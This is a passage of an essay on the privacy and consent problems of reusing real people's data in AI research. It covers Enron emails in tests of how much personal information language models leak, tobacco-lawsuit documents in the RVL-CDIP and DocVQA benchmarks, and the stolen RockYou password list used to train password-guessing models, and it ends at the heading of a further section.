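*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeated the tests. With five examples from the same domain, GPT-4 got 48.19% of the addresses right. With examples from other domains, neither model reached 1%. A capable model can infer Huang and colleagues' rule from five examples, and that rule got 46.85% right on almost the same list. The researchers nevertheless treated GPT-4's higher score as a sign that the model leaks its training data.

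The results from prompts with real email text are stronger evidence, but they don't establish that OpenAI trained on the emails. GPT-3.5 completed up to 5.23% of the addresses and GPT-4 up to 3.97%, about as many as a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, and *DecodingTrust* only hypothesizes that it included the Enron emails, because they are in the Pile. The text before an address also often contains the owner's name or employer, which could help a model guess it, and copies of the emails are scattered across the web.

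The choice of measure can blur the distinction further. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed models, separately measures how often a model gets the whole address right, the part before the @ sign right, and the domain right, then averages the three into a "leakage rate". By that formula, GPT-4's best result in *DecodingTrust* would be 65%, mostly because it repeated a domain that was already in the prompt.

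*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the prompt gives away in each test with an overlap score, which is roughly the share of the email address that already appears in the prompt. A prompt with a person's full name and company already contains most of a typical work address. The researchers argue that a correct answer is evidence of memory only when the overlap is low.

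The main experiments used models trained on web text in dozens of languages. At any level of overlap, those models did about as well on addresses outside their training data as on addresses inside it, which suggests guessing. A later experiment used Enron addresses to test GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Given the preceding text, GPT-J produced 333 correct addresses, or 0.95%. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the failures. Prompts that supplied only a name yielded 28 correct addresses, half of them at general email services such as Hotmail.

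This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated recall. It doesn't rule out recall, because a test restricted to low overlap leaves out most people, whose addresses contain their names. The Enron part also lacks the comparison with unseen addresses that makes the multilingual result convincing. Huang and colleagues made that comparison for Enron and found a gap. Repetition is one likely reason the results differ, since an address in a much-quoted email signature can occur hundreds of times in the Pile.

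### Whose details come out

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, directly tested whether models repeat contact details from the Enron emails. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original Enron corpus and the Pile's version of it. Then they prompted seven models trained on the Pile, with 70 million to six billion parameters, and checked the output against the list. They did 63 runs of 5,000 prompts each.

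Most of what looked like personal data was invented. In one setting, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo generated an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, of which 27 were on the list. Counting every string with an @ sign would have overstated the leakage sixtyfold.

Across all runs, the models produced 1,843 real addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers. Larger models produced more. Among the Pythia models, which differ only in size, the smallest produced an average of one real address per run when prompted with an empty email header, and the largest tested produced 263. GPT-J produced 374 from the same header, nearly as many as the 413 it produced when the prompts began with real Enron text.

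The result with the empty header weakens Huang and colleagues' reassuring argument that anyone able to prompt a model with the right text must already have the emails. Here the person prompting knew no names and had no Enron text, but received hundreds of real people's addresses. However, such a person can't choose whose details appear, and many of the addresses belong to a company that closed two decades ago.

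How often an address occurred in the training data made an enormous difference:

| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2 to 13 | 67,229 | 314 | 0.5% |
| 14 to 49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

EleutherAI's decision not to remove duplicate emails therefore probably exposed more people's details than necessary. The risk falls mainly on people who sent many emails, because their signatures appear in every message and every quoted reply. The man in hospital from the opening example was mentioned once, in a colleague's apology, so he would be among the least likely to appear in a model's output, unless the apology was repeated in a long chain of replies.

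These counts mix recall with guessing too. Makhlouf and colleagues kept Enron's own addresses on the list, so a model could get an address right by combining a common first name and surname with the company's domain. They accept this because a real person's contact details come out either way. Frequent addresses may also belong to people with common names, which would make them easier to guess. Phone numbers are better evidence of memory because nobody can derive one from a name. They show the same pattern, with the rate rising from 1.4% for numbers that occur once to 26.3% for those that occur at least 46 times. But colleagues' office numbers often differ only in the last few digits, so some of these could also be lucky guesses.

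Better controls are possible, though hard to build. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tests for passages of text rather than addresses, using 10,000 Enron emails and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its control is a set of 2,000 emails from another collection, which should not have been in the models' training data. To build this set, the researchers had to discard many messages that contained news articles, because the models had probably been trained on copies of those articles from the web.

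A failed extraction test doesn't prove that a model has lost the information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that further training can make Enron addresses easier to recover again, but only if the model had seen them before. The effect was much weaker when names and addresses were paired at random.

Models trained on the Pile add some exposure because they output real contact details to people who never downloaded the emails. For any one person named once or twice, this added exposure is very small compared with that from the searchable copies online. However, nearly all the tests concern addresses and phone numbers, which a program can check automatically. They do not establish how often a model repeats that someone was ill, in debt or about to be dismissed, which people in the emails would probably mind most.

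### Mailboxes for assistants and agents

More recent projects use the emails as a stand-in for a customer's own files. *Decomposed Trust* calls them "a realistic proxy" for the archives that company assistants search. Here the model doesn't need to have memorised anything, because software gives it the relevant emails.

EnronQA, a benchmark that Michael Ryan and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether a system can find the right message in a mailbox and answer a question from it. It has 103,638 emails from 150 mailboxes and 528,304 question-and-answer pairs. Language models wrote the questions. The same year, OpenPipe, a company that makes tools for training agents, used Enron mailboxes to train ART·E, an agent that searches a person's email and answers questions about it. The training software rewarded the agent for correct answers, so the mailboxes served as a training environment.

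Both projects are useful, and hard to carry out with invented mail, which tends to lack the clutter and half-finished conversations of a real office. But besides adding another copy of the emails, they create new text from them. The answer to a question about why the analyst's delivery figure was late might be that a colleague was in hospital. The benchmark would then contain that fact separately from the email. If the man later had the email deleted, the question and answer would remain unless someone thought to look for them.

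This exposure comes from the benchmark's files and from every system that reads them, so extraction tests do not measure it. The employees' messages were a tiny part of the Pile, but in the benchmark an agent practises being a particular former employee's personal assistant, using that person's actual mail.

### Handling the data again to measure the leak

Checking whether a model has leaked a real address requires a list of real addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues had to extract more than 110,000 contact details from the emails before they could count leaks. They say they used Enron because no other public corpus has plentiful real personal details and is also documented as part of models' training data. Research meant to protect privacy therefore keeps using the same people's personal details, and those people did not agree to the research either.

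Huang and colleagues wrote that using the Enron emails let them do the work without "any additional privacy cost". They noted that gathering other personal information would require the owners' consent under privacy laws and take more time and money. So the emails are attractive partly because researchers don't have to ask for consent. Their claim about privacy is reasonable for their own study, which used only email addresses and replaced them with strings of letters in the published examples.

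*Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) later reused the Enron email addresses and added phone numbers. The researchers had ChatGPT read the emails that contained phone numbers and pick out the owners' names, which gave them 3,113 pairs of names and numbers. In doing so, they sent the text of the emails to a commercial service to test how well models connect people with their phone numbers. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for checking the behaviour of language models, reuses prompts from *DecodingTrust* and prints one in its appendix with real names and private email addresses. An example with invented names would have explained the method equally well.

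Some tests add the emails to models that may not have contained them. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned newer models, including Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 3, on Enron's emails and then measured what leaked. This gives researchers control over what the models are trained on, but it also creates new models that can leak the emails.

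Some of this work can use invented data instead of real data. *The Secret Sharer* planted artificial secrets, which works whenever the tester also trains the model. One part of *DecodingTrust* used prompts that combined real Enron names and addresses with randomly generated passwords and Social Security numbers, though invented names would have worked too. Makhlouf and colleagues used 525 synthetic conversations to test whether models can infer personal traits such as age and location, and gave ethical considerations as a reason. If a model has already trained on the Pile, a tester can't plant secrets in its training data and has to check for the real details.

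## Tobacco lawsuit documents in tests of document reading

In the 1990s, US states sued tobacco companies, which had to hand over internal records in discovery. Those records later supplied all the pages for one standard test of software that reads scanned documents, and some of the pages for another. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 ended dozens of the lawsuits. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agreement required the companies to send the documents to a depository in Minnesota and post them on public websites.

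### From the settlement to the benchmarks

The library belongs to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which created the tobacco archive in 2002 to keep the documents permanently available in one place. The American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking group, funded it with a gift. By December 2023 the archive held over 15 million documents, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Collection Development Policy* (2024). Most date from 1950 to 2003, and they include emails, memos, scientific reports and letters from consumers. Digging into Data, a research programme, counted more than 800 publications that had used them.

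The UCSF Industry Documents Library offers its collections for purposes such as research, teaching and news reporting under fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's permission. It says users may include documents in a non-commercial project if fair use covers the project. It also offers the text of the whole archive in bulk. These terms address copyright but not whether a smoker who wrote to a cigarette maker agreed to have the letter used.

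The first large copy for computer science was IIT-CDIP, released in 2006. The Illinois Institute of Technology built it from the documents of the states' lawsuit, according to *Complex Document Information Processing (CDIP) dataset*, a catalogue entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis released a labelled sample of it, now known as RVL-CDIP, in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval* (2015). The makers of the DocVQA dataset instead downloaded documents directly from the UCSF library and picked pages by hand, according to *DocVQA* (2020). They used files from the tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil fuel industries, and favoured food and nutrition documents because many of those scans were clearer.

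| Collection | Year | Size | Where the documents came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF tobacco archive | 2002 | Over 15 million documents by December 2023 | Tobacco companies, through the settlement and other litigation |
| IIT-CDIP | 2006 | About 7 million documents, or 40 million pages | The UCSF archive |
| RVL-CDIP | 2015 | 400,000 pages | IIT-CDIP |
| DocVQA | 2020 | 12,767 pages from 6,071 documents | The UCSF library's files on five industries |

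Developers also train models on these documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) surveyed 34 papers that reported results on RVL-CDIP. In 22 of them, the researchers had first trained their models on IIT-CDIP or a collection derived from it. A person's letter in the archive may therefore have been used to train a document-reading model even if it is in neither benchmark.

### One page in both tests

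Suppose a chemist sent her résumé to a cigarette company in 1985. It lists her 1979 doctorate, her date of birth and her Social Security number.

In RVL-CDIP, a model receives an image of a page, usually the first of a document, and must choose one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, invoice or résumé. Its score is the share of pages for which its choice matches the dataset's label. Developers usually train a model on 320,000 pages, adjust it on another 40,000 and test it on the remaining 40,000.

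In DocVQA, the model receives a page and a question, such as "In what year did the applicant receive her doctorate?" The answer is usually text on the page. *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (Mathew, Tito and colleagues, 2020) describes 50,000 pairs of questions and answers.

DocVQA gives partial credit for answers that are close to correct. Let *d* be the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the model's answer into the correct one, and let *L* be the length of the longer of the two. The score for a question is 1 − *d*/*L* if *d*/*L* is below 0.5, and zero otherwise. The overall score is the average across questions. If the model answers "1978" for the chemist's doctorate, one of four characters is wrong and it scores 0.75. This is sensible for small misreadings of a blurred scan, but a model can also score well while getting dates and amounts wrong.

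DocVQA's organisers had evaluated more than 750 submissions from 44 users by the time of the *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021), and the newest public entries had raised performance by about 2%.

### Social Security numbers in the résumés

Larson, Lim and Leach (2023), in *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP*, examined a sample of the benchmark by eye. They drew 1,000 pages from each of the 16 categories of the test set. Reading the résumés, they found far more than the contact details they expected:

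| Personal detail | Share of 1,000 résumé pages |
|---|---|
| Date of birth | 43.6% |
| Place of birth | 19.9% |
| Marital or family status | 11.4% |
| Citizenship | 8.9% |
| US Social Security number | 7.7% |

Larson and others later searched the whole benchmark. A team of nine people marked 11 kinds of sensitive detail by hand, and Larson and Leach reported that such details appeared on 15,956 pages, or 4% of RVL-CDIP. The details included 12,800 dates of birth, 3,908 home addresses, 60 statements about someone's health and 2,342 full or partial Social Security numbers. If the rate in the 2023 sample holds for all 25,000 or so résumé pages, about 1,900 of them contain a Social Security number, so most of the Social Security numbers are probably on résumés.

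The résumé category also includes biographical sketches like those scientists submit with applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Many of the people exposed may therefore be researchers who never worked for a tobacco company. In those decades employers routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, so it was normal to write one on a form.

The team did not use crowdworkers because that would have shown the pages to many more people. This was more careful than *SARA*, which had crowdworkers read Enron's emails. The team also had reason not to rely on software. Of four commercial and open-source detectors, the best found 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers and the worst found 70%. None could detect seven of the 11 kinds of detail.

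DocVQA has the same problem on a smaller scale, with personal details on 360 pages and 70 full or partial Social Security numbers.

### Wrong labels, repeated pages and high scores

The 2023 study also raised doubts about what RVL-CDIP measures. Harley and colleagues had not published definitions of the 16 categories, so Larson, Lim and Leach wrote their own and checked a sample of the labels against them. They judged 8.1% of the sampled labels to be wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.6% for résumés to 16.9% for letters. A further 1.7% of pages fitted more than one category.

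To measure overlap between the training and test pages, the researchers used a program to find the most similar training page for each test page, and checked 1,086 of the closest pairs by eye. In the half of the test set with the closest matches, about 64% of pages had either a duplicate in the training set or a page that used the same template, such as two invoices from one supplier. Halving that figure, they estimated that at least 32% of the whole test set overlaps with the training set. *Modular Multimodal Architecture for Document Classification* (2019) had already mentioned duplicates, but without an estimate on this scale.

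The full audit found somewhat higher rates of error and overlap. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels, and Larson and Leach put the error rate at 10.5% and the overlap at 35.2%. The error rate depends on how the categories are defined, and other people might define them differently, especially letters and memos. The reviewers relabelled 3,878 letters, 3,253 of them as memos.

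Even so, the wrong labels make the highest scores hard to trust. The reviewers gave a new label to 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages. A model that always chose the right category would be marked wrong on all of those, so it could score at most about 97.1%. Three models have higher reported scores, including LayoutLLM, a 2024 model with the highest, 98.8%. By the reviewers' definitions, a model can reach such a score only by reproducing some of the labeling mistakes.

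Classifiers can easily learn some of the labelling mistakes. The collection contains hundreds of copies of a notice that a document's image is not available online, most of them labelled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called every such notice in the test set an advertisement. Classifiers can also use the identification codes that lawyers stamp on each page in discovery, which appear on 92% of RVL-CDIP. A classifier that used only features of the codes got 69% of the labels right, whereas random guessing would get about 6%.

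RVL-CDIP therefore no longer distinguishes between the best specialised models. Successive versions of LayoutLM, a widely used family of such models, differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, while switching the software that extracts text from the pages changes a model's accuracy by four to eight points.

The test is also a poor guide to how well general models read documents. Larson and Leach tried four language models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, without training them on the benchmark. These models correctly classified 78% to 88% of about 1,000 newer pages from other sources, but scored about 20 to 23 percentage points lower on RVL-CDIP's test pages. Specialised models that use only the page image showed the reverse pattern, scoring 22 to 28 points lower on the newer pages. Success on RVL-CDIP therefore depends in large part on familiarity with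 how the tobacco archive was filed.

### A corrected copy beside the original

Larson and Leach released a corrected version of RVL-CDIP in 2026, along with versions of DocVQA and three smaller datasets without the personal details. A program erased each detail and, in most cases, wrote an invented one in its place, matching the typeface and the noise of the scan. They did this rather than black the details out because a DocVQA question would be impossible to answer if a black box covered the answer. The chemist's résumé, for example, would show a different birthday and Social Security number but still look like it was from 1985.

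Replacing the real numbers barely reduced accuracy. On 445 résumés, a classifier gave each page the same label before and after the replacement. This undermines the argument that researchers need the real numbers to test document classification.

But the original RVL-CDIP, with the personal details in it, is still available from its existing sources. Hugging Face, one of those sources, recorded 1,765 downloads in the month before 9 February 2023. Researchers who want to compare a new model with published scores have a reason to keep using the original, since nearly all of those scores come from it. The five cleaned datasets also don't include IIT-CDIP, which has about seven million documents and probably many more personal details than the sample.

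Larson and Leach kept private their list of where the personal details appear. Publishing it would have helped other holders clean their copies, but it would also have shown anyone with the original where to find each Social Security number. They could still share the list confidentially with the UCSF library, whose staff could then check the same pages in the archive.

### What the archive will remove

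The UCSF Industry Documents Library gives two rather different answers to people who find information about themselves in its archive. In its FAQ, it says it cannot remove or substantially edit documents it did not create. It promises to black out only what a California law, SB 1386, requires it to protect, including Social Security numbers, driving licence numbers, financial account details and medical information.

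The library's 2024 policy is more generous. It also protects home addresses, dates of birth and employees' personal matters unrelated to the company, such as "emails discussing vacation or sick leave". The message about the man in hospital from the opening example would probably qualify. When someone reports such information, the policy requires staff to:

1. take the document offline immediately
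2. review it with the university's legal and privacy experts
3. decide whether to restore it, publish a redacted version or, if it is wholly personal, remove it from the archive
4. explain the decision in writing if asked

This procedure is much better than the one FERC offered Enron's employees, who had ten days to request permanent removal. It has no deadline, and the document comes down before the review. People still have to find the document first, but they can search the archive for their own names.

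Some settlements limit what the library may redact. In its opioid archive, agreements with the drug maker Mallinckrodt and the consultancy McKinsey do not count company employees' names as confidential personal information. Readers can ask the library to check whether a redaction can be lifted.

The library tries to remove protected details before anyone complains, but it acknowledges that documents may still contain them. DocVQA provides some evidence of how often they do. It took its pages directly from the library around 2020, long after the library opened, and those pages still contained 70 full or partial Social Security numbers. Nobody could check 15 million documents by hand, as Larson's team did with 400,000 pages, and the automatic detectors' performance suggests that software alone would miss some protected details.

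Correcting a document in the archive doesn't change the copies in the benchmarks. The policy doesn't include contacting people who have already downloaded a document, and IIT-CDIP is a copy from 2006. If UCSF blacked out the chemist's number, it would remain in IIT-CDIP, in the original RVL-CDIP and in any private copies, much as withdrawn versions of the Enron data stayed in circulation. She might also have to find more than one copy of her page, since about 58% of the résumés in RVL-CDIP's test set have a near-duplicate in the training set, though some of these are the same form with other people's details.

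### Who could have agreed

The tobacco companies have the weakest complaint. They handed over their records under court order and agreed to publish them as part of a multibillion-dollar settlement. Their consent was hardly free, but a company accused of harming its customers should not need to consent before the public sees the evidence.

The public health case for the archive is also strong, because its documents show how the industry approached research, marketing and regulation. That justifies naming the executives who made decisions and the scientists who took the industry's money, even if they object. As with Enron, it doesn't justify publishing a job applicant's Social Security number or the home address of someone who wrote in about a cigarette. Under its policy, the library makes roughly this distinction, redacting personal details but keeping what matters to the litigation and to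 public accountability.

A benchmark for reading documents needs a different justification, because its results don't add to anyone's knowledge of tobacco. Its defenders could argue that it indirectly helps the researchers for whom the settlement opened the archive, since most of the documents are scans and better reading software makes them easier to search. This is a reasonable argument for testing software on the tobacco files, but a weaker one for a general benchmark whose results developers use to build systems for processing insurance claims or office records. Neither use requires real Social Security numbers, as the experiment with the 445 résumés showed.

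Larson and Leach point out that the employees, job applicants and correspondents in the files were not parties to the lawsuits and did not consent to this use. They add that "their consent can no longer be obtained", which is true of those who have died. But the documents run to 2006, and many of the younger applicants, whose full names are on their résumés, are presumably still alive. Tracing thousands of them from old addresses would be slow and expensive, and some might be distressed to learn how their records had been used.

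Asking new people for documents would be easier. Larson and Leach argue that a replacement for RVL-CDIP could be far smaller, because current models need much less labelled training data than the 320,000 pages in the original. The makers of a smaller benchmark could collect résumés and letters from people who agree to share them, or write fictional ones.

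## The RockYou breach and the ethics of research on stolen data

Nobody with authority over RockYou's passwords agreed to release them, whereas a regulator published the Enron emails and a legal settlement opened the tobacco files. RockYou, a California company, made games and other applications for social networks. In December 2009 hackers obtained about 32 million usernames and passwords, which the company had stored in plain text, according to SC Media's *RockYou to pay FTC $250K after breach of 32M passwords*. The list has since become standard data for training and testing models of how people choose passwords.

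### The breach and the settlement

Many people used RockYou's site to make slide shows from their photos. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, users had to enter their email address and the password to their email account to save a slide show. The breach therefore put their email accounts at risk as well as their slide shows.

In March 2012 the FTC accused RockYou of promoting its security while leaving users' data open to hackers, and of collecting email addresses and passwords from about 179,000 children without their parents' consent. The company's privacy policy stated that it did not knowingly collect information from anyone under 13 (FTC, 2012). But RockYou asked users for their date of birth and still accepted the children's registrations.

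RockYou settled without admitting it had broken the law. It agreed to pay $250,000, undergo outside security audits every other year for 20 years, and delete information it had collected from children under 13. The penalty covered only the charges about children and came to about $1.40 per child. RockYou's chief executive, Lisa Marino, said the events were more than two years old and the company had long since removed the features involved, according to Associated Press' *FTC, RockYou settle over exposed email passwords* (2012).

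The deletion requirement applied to RockYou's own records, not to copies of the stolen list. If the list includes the children's passwords, which seems likely, researchers are still training models on data that the settlement required RockYou to destroy.

### Nobody to ask for removal

The RockYou breach exposed users' passwords without legal authority, notice or any procedure for removal. Users had entered them to use a service, the company had not offered them to the public, and most countries outlaw breaking into computers. The FTC treated the exposure as a failure to protect users.

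Leaked passwords are a particularly clear case under contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. An office email is meant for at least one other reader, but a password is meant only for the system that checks it, so it is hard to think of any norm of the original setting under which a stranger should receive it.

People named in the Enron emails or the tobacco archive had a custodian they could write to, but a RockYou user would have to contact everyone who has uploaded a copy of the leaked passwords. Changing a password protects the account but doesn't protect personal details in the old password, such as a child's name or a birthday.

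In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr advise researchers to start with how the leaked data first became public. By that test, RockYou's list is worse than Enron's email, even though a typical password reveals much less than a typical mailbox.

### How the list became standard data

A password model learns from real passwords and generates strings that people might choose. Websites can use it to warn customers about weak passwords, and attackers can use it to guess passwords. Researchers usually hold back part of a leaked list and measure how much of it the model reproduces, so they use real people's passwords for both training and testing.

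*PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) describes how this practice developed. PassGAN, published in 2019, was the first model of its type and was trained on the RockYou list. PassGPT followed in 2023, with a design based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The paper's own model, PassGPT+, starts with GPT-2 already trained on ordinary web text and is then trained further on RockYou.

They cite a 2018 upload to Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, as their source for the list. After removing passwords longer than ten characters, they had about 11.9 million entries. *MoPE* (2025), a paper on another password model, puts RockYou at 32,582,532 passwords. The length limit probably explains only part of the difference, and the Kaggle copy may also list each distinct password only once. As with Enron, researchers who name the same dataset may be using different versions.

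Recent papers defend their use of the data in similar terms. *KAPG* (2025) uses RockYou and eleven other password datasets, and notes that all come from public sources and are widely used in the field. The *MoPE* researchers promise not to store, redistribute or exploit their datasets beyond what the research needs. But in part of their work they used email addresses to link each person's passwords across sites, and found more than three per person on average. This linking weakens the usual reassurance that password researchers study strings of characters and not people.

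Anand and colleagues argue that because their datasets were already public and widely studied, their work creates no new attack capabilities against "any specific user population". Their results make this hard to accept. Without retraining, their model kept 79% of its success rate on passwords from a 2020 leak. They themselves warn that an attacker with such a model would remain effective against users of different services. The risk therefore extends to people whose data was never in the RockYou breach.

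### What Thomas and colleagues found

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examines how researchers justify such work. Its definition of illicit origin includes data obtained by exploiting a security flaw, disclosed by accident or leaked without authorisation. The paper compares 28 works on subjects including malware, passwords, diplomatic cables and the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies.

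Twelve of the works had a section on ethics. Thomas and colleagues chose works partly because they discussed ethics, so the share in the whole field may well have been lower. None of the researchers obtained informed consent from the people in the data.

Ethics boards, the committees that review research plans at universities, played little part:

- 24 works did not mention a board.
- Two reported that they were exempt from review. One gave the absence of personal information as a reason, though its data probably contained email addresses.
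- Two had approval, but only because the researchers had also run surveys or other studies with participants.

The five password studies, three of which used RockYou, were more careful than many of the others. All five identified possible harms and described safeguards. In one, the researchers treated their lists as confidential and would share them only with researchers who agreed to follow ethical standards, which is a much stricter policy than citing a public download.

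Thomas and colleagues concluded that every paper using such data should have an ethics section, and that ethics boards should ask whether research could harm people instead of exempting it because nobody takes part directly. Progress since then looks slow. *Ethical and Privacy Considerations with Location Based Data Research* (Tonetto, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) cites a later review in which almost two-thirds of 117 internet measurement papers had no ethics section, though those papers did not necessarily use stolen data. Anand and colleagues discuss the risk of misuse but mention no ethics review.

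One obstacle is that many boards were set up for medical research and know little about computing. Some institutions are building that expertise. In *Ethical responsibility is an integral part of academic freedom*, Michely (2026) interviews two philosophers who have been developing a research ethics office at CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre, since July 2024.

### The conditions for using hacked data

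*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts *The Belmont Report* to computing. It keeps Belmont's three principles of respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit) and justice, and adds respect for law and the public interest. It also asks researchers to consider people the research affects but does not study directly, including victims of computer crime.

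The report accepts that getting consent from everyone in a large dataset may be impossible. Under the US rules it describes, an ethics board can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, does not harm people's rights or welfare, and could not practically be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform people afterwards.

Research on bare passwords could plausibly meet these conditions, except perhaps the last. To contact RockYou's users, a researcher would need their stolen email addresses, and it's better for the users' privacy if the researcher never has those. But the decision belongs to the board. *The Menlo Report* warns that data with identifying fields may need review even if anyone can download it, and recommends destroying risky data after the research and a reasonable retention period.

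In 2021 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena proposed six conditions for research on hacked data. According to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, they consider such research unethical by default and allow exceptions only after a formal ethics assessment. The conditions below follow The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021), and the right-hand column applies them to RockYou.

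| Condition | Research on the RockYou list |
|---|---|
| The social value is high and clearly outweighs the possible harm | Plausible for studies that improve password rules, less so for a slightly better guessing model |
| Conventional methods could not have produced the data | Partly met, because surveys and anonymised company data can answer some of the same questions |
| Identifiable people give explicit, informed consent; if that is impossible, the risk must be minimal and the benefit obvious | Nobody asked the users; the risk is low for most bare passwords and higher for those linked to an email address |
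| Researchers record how and where they obtained the data | Easy to meet, but a link to an upload does not show who copied or altered the list |
| Researchers protect privacy and state openly that they lacked consent | Possible, though calling the data "public" does not tell readers that its owners never agreed |
| An ethics board reviews the work | Uncommon in the works that Thomas and colleagues compared |

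Ienca gave a slightly different list in an ETH News interview, *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. It leaves out consent and instead requires that the project put nobody at greater risk than the hack already had. A careful study of passwords alone could meet that version fairly easily. Under The Register's version, the researchers would also have to explain why they could not ask for consent.

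Ienca also said that scientists may generally analyse hacked data that others have posted publicly, although downloading it might count as possessing stolen property in some countries. He knew of no scientist who had faced charges for this.

### Arguments for and against

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) uses research on stolen data as an example of a moral dilemma. People who judge such research by its consequences can reach a different answer from people who start with duties and rights. The defence of using RockYou is mostly about consequences.

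Attackers already have the list, so researchers do not protect anyone from them by refusing to use it. Defenders can use it to learn which passwords are weak and improve their rules. The security firm Imperva analysed the list and found that many users relied on passwords that were easy to guess, according to Threatpost's *RockYou Agrees to $250K FTC Fine Over Loss Of 32m Passwords*. Thomas and colleagues accept this kind of argument if the research does not cause more harm than it prevents. The argument is strongest for the early studies. After more than fifteen years, defenders probably learn less from a new model trained on the same list, but it may still help attackers.

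Defenders of using leaked passwords also say that nothing else is as good. People may invent different passwords for a survey than they would for a real account. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) describes some alternatives. The researcher Joseph Bonneau analysed more than 69 million anonymised Yahoo passwords, and another group proposed a way to train a shared model without participants handing over their raw passwords. Neither fully replaces a list that anyone can download and use to compare results. But Bonneau opposes ever collecting users' passwords in readable form. If he is right, one reason RockYou has no lawful equivalent is that no responsible company would create one.

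One objection is that using stolen data rewards theft. The RockYou hackers probably did not have academic research in mind, so the objection has little force against using the data they stole, but it has more against a field that relies on new breaches. Researchers in one study that Thomas and colleagues discuss called it a "mixed blessing" that they could not study passwords for high-value targets, such as bank accounts, until someone leaked them. Anand and colleagues needed a more recent leak to find out whether their model still worked.

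Another objection is that each use wrongs the victims again. EleutherAI has argued, about parts of the Pile, that reuse adds no harm. That reply is more convincing for a bare password from 2009 than for a private email, and it does not answer the objection that the use itself is wrong even if it causes no further harm.

The list's popularity has also made its use seem normal. Several researchers have cited earlier publications as a justification, which Thomas and colleagues call a poor argument because the earlier work may have been unethical or may have used the data differently. This objection is the hardest to answer for RockYou. A researcher who downloads a "common password list" from Kaggle and cites a dozen earlier papers can easily overlook that the data was stolen.

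### When the records hold names and beliefs

Stolen records can do much more damage when they identify people. In 2015, hackers published the user database of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Attempts to expose the site's users led to broken relationships, imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality, and suicide. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) recount this case in *Ethical Conundrums*, then explain why they still decided to use hacked data.

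Their data came from two sites associated with far-right extremism. Iron March was a message board with more than 1,500 accounts, whose full database appeared online in 2019. Gab is a social network whose 2021 breach exposed over 40 million posts, some of them private. The researchers wanted to identify online behaviour that precedes real-world violence. They applied Ienca and Vayena's conditions one by one, and an ethics committee at Victoria University in Australia approved the project.

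The case that the data was unique was much stronger for Iron March than it is for leaked passwords. Extremists rarely volunteer for research, their sites often disappear, and Gab restricts automated collection. Iron March's users wrote candidly because they did not expect outsiders to read their messages. Their candor makes the data valuable, but it also makes reading it a more serious intrusion.

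Seeking consent raised problems here that it doesn't in the case of RockYou. To ask permission, the researchers would have had to identify the users, which would have put them in danger. Some might have left the movement and would be distressed to hear from a researcher, while others might harass the team. The committee therefore waived consent. Waldek and colleagues rightly add that users would be unlikely to agree to research that works against their aims. But an expected refusal doesn't make permission unnecessary, so the value of preventing violence and the safeguards have to justify proceeding without it.

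Those safeguards were correspondingly stricter. The team promised to replace usernames with codes before analysis, study patterns instead of individuals, and avoid direct quotations. It obtained the Gab data from Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that limits access to verified journalists and researchers, and will not share it. Waldek and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still identify users by comparing the results with copies of the data online.

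Other researchers have decided against using hacked data. Poor and Davidson were studying the crowdfunding site Patreon when hackers released its entire database in 2015. They disagreed at first, according to the account they wrote the following year, which was reissued as Data & Society's *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2026). One thought the data was now as public as a newspaper archive, and the other thought using it would fail several ethical tests. They decided not to use it because they could collect the public information they needed from Patreon's website without seeing anyone's private messages. Waldek and colleagues quote their reasoning: "we want this data but we don't need it".

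Research on data that includes names and beliefs can therefore do more harm, though it is sometimes more valuable. Exactly how the data is used also matters more. The Australian committee approved a study of patterns in language and behaviour, but training a language model on the same posts would need a separate assessment, because the model might memorise a private post and reproduce it.

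## The Epstein files: release ordered by Congress

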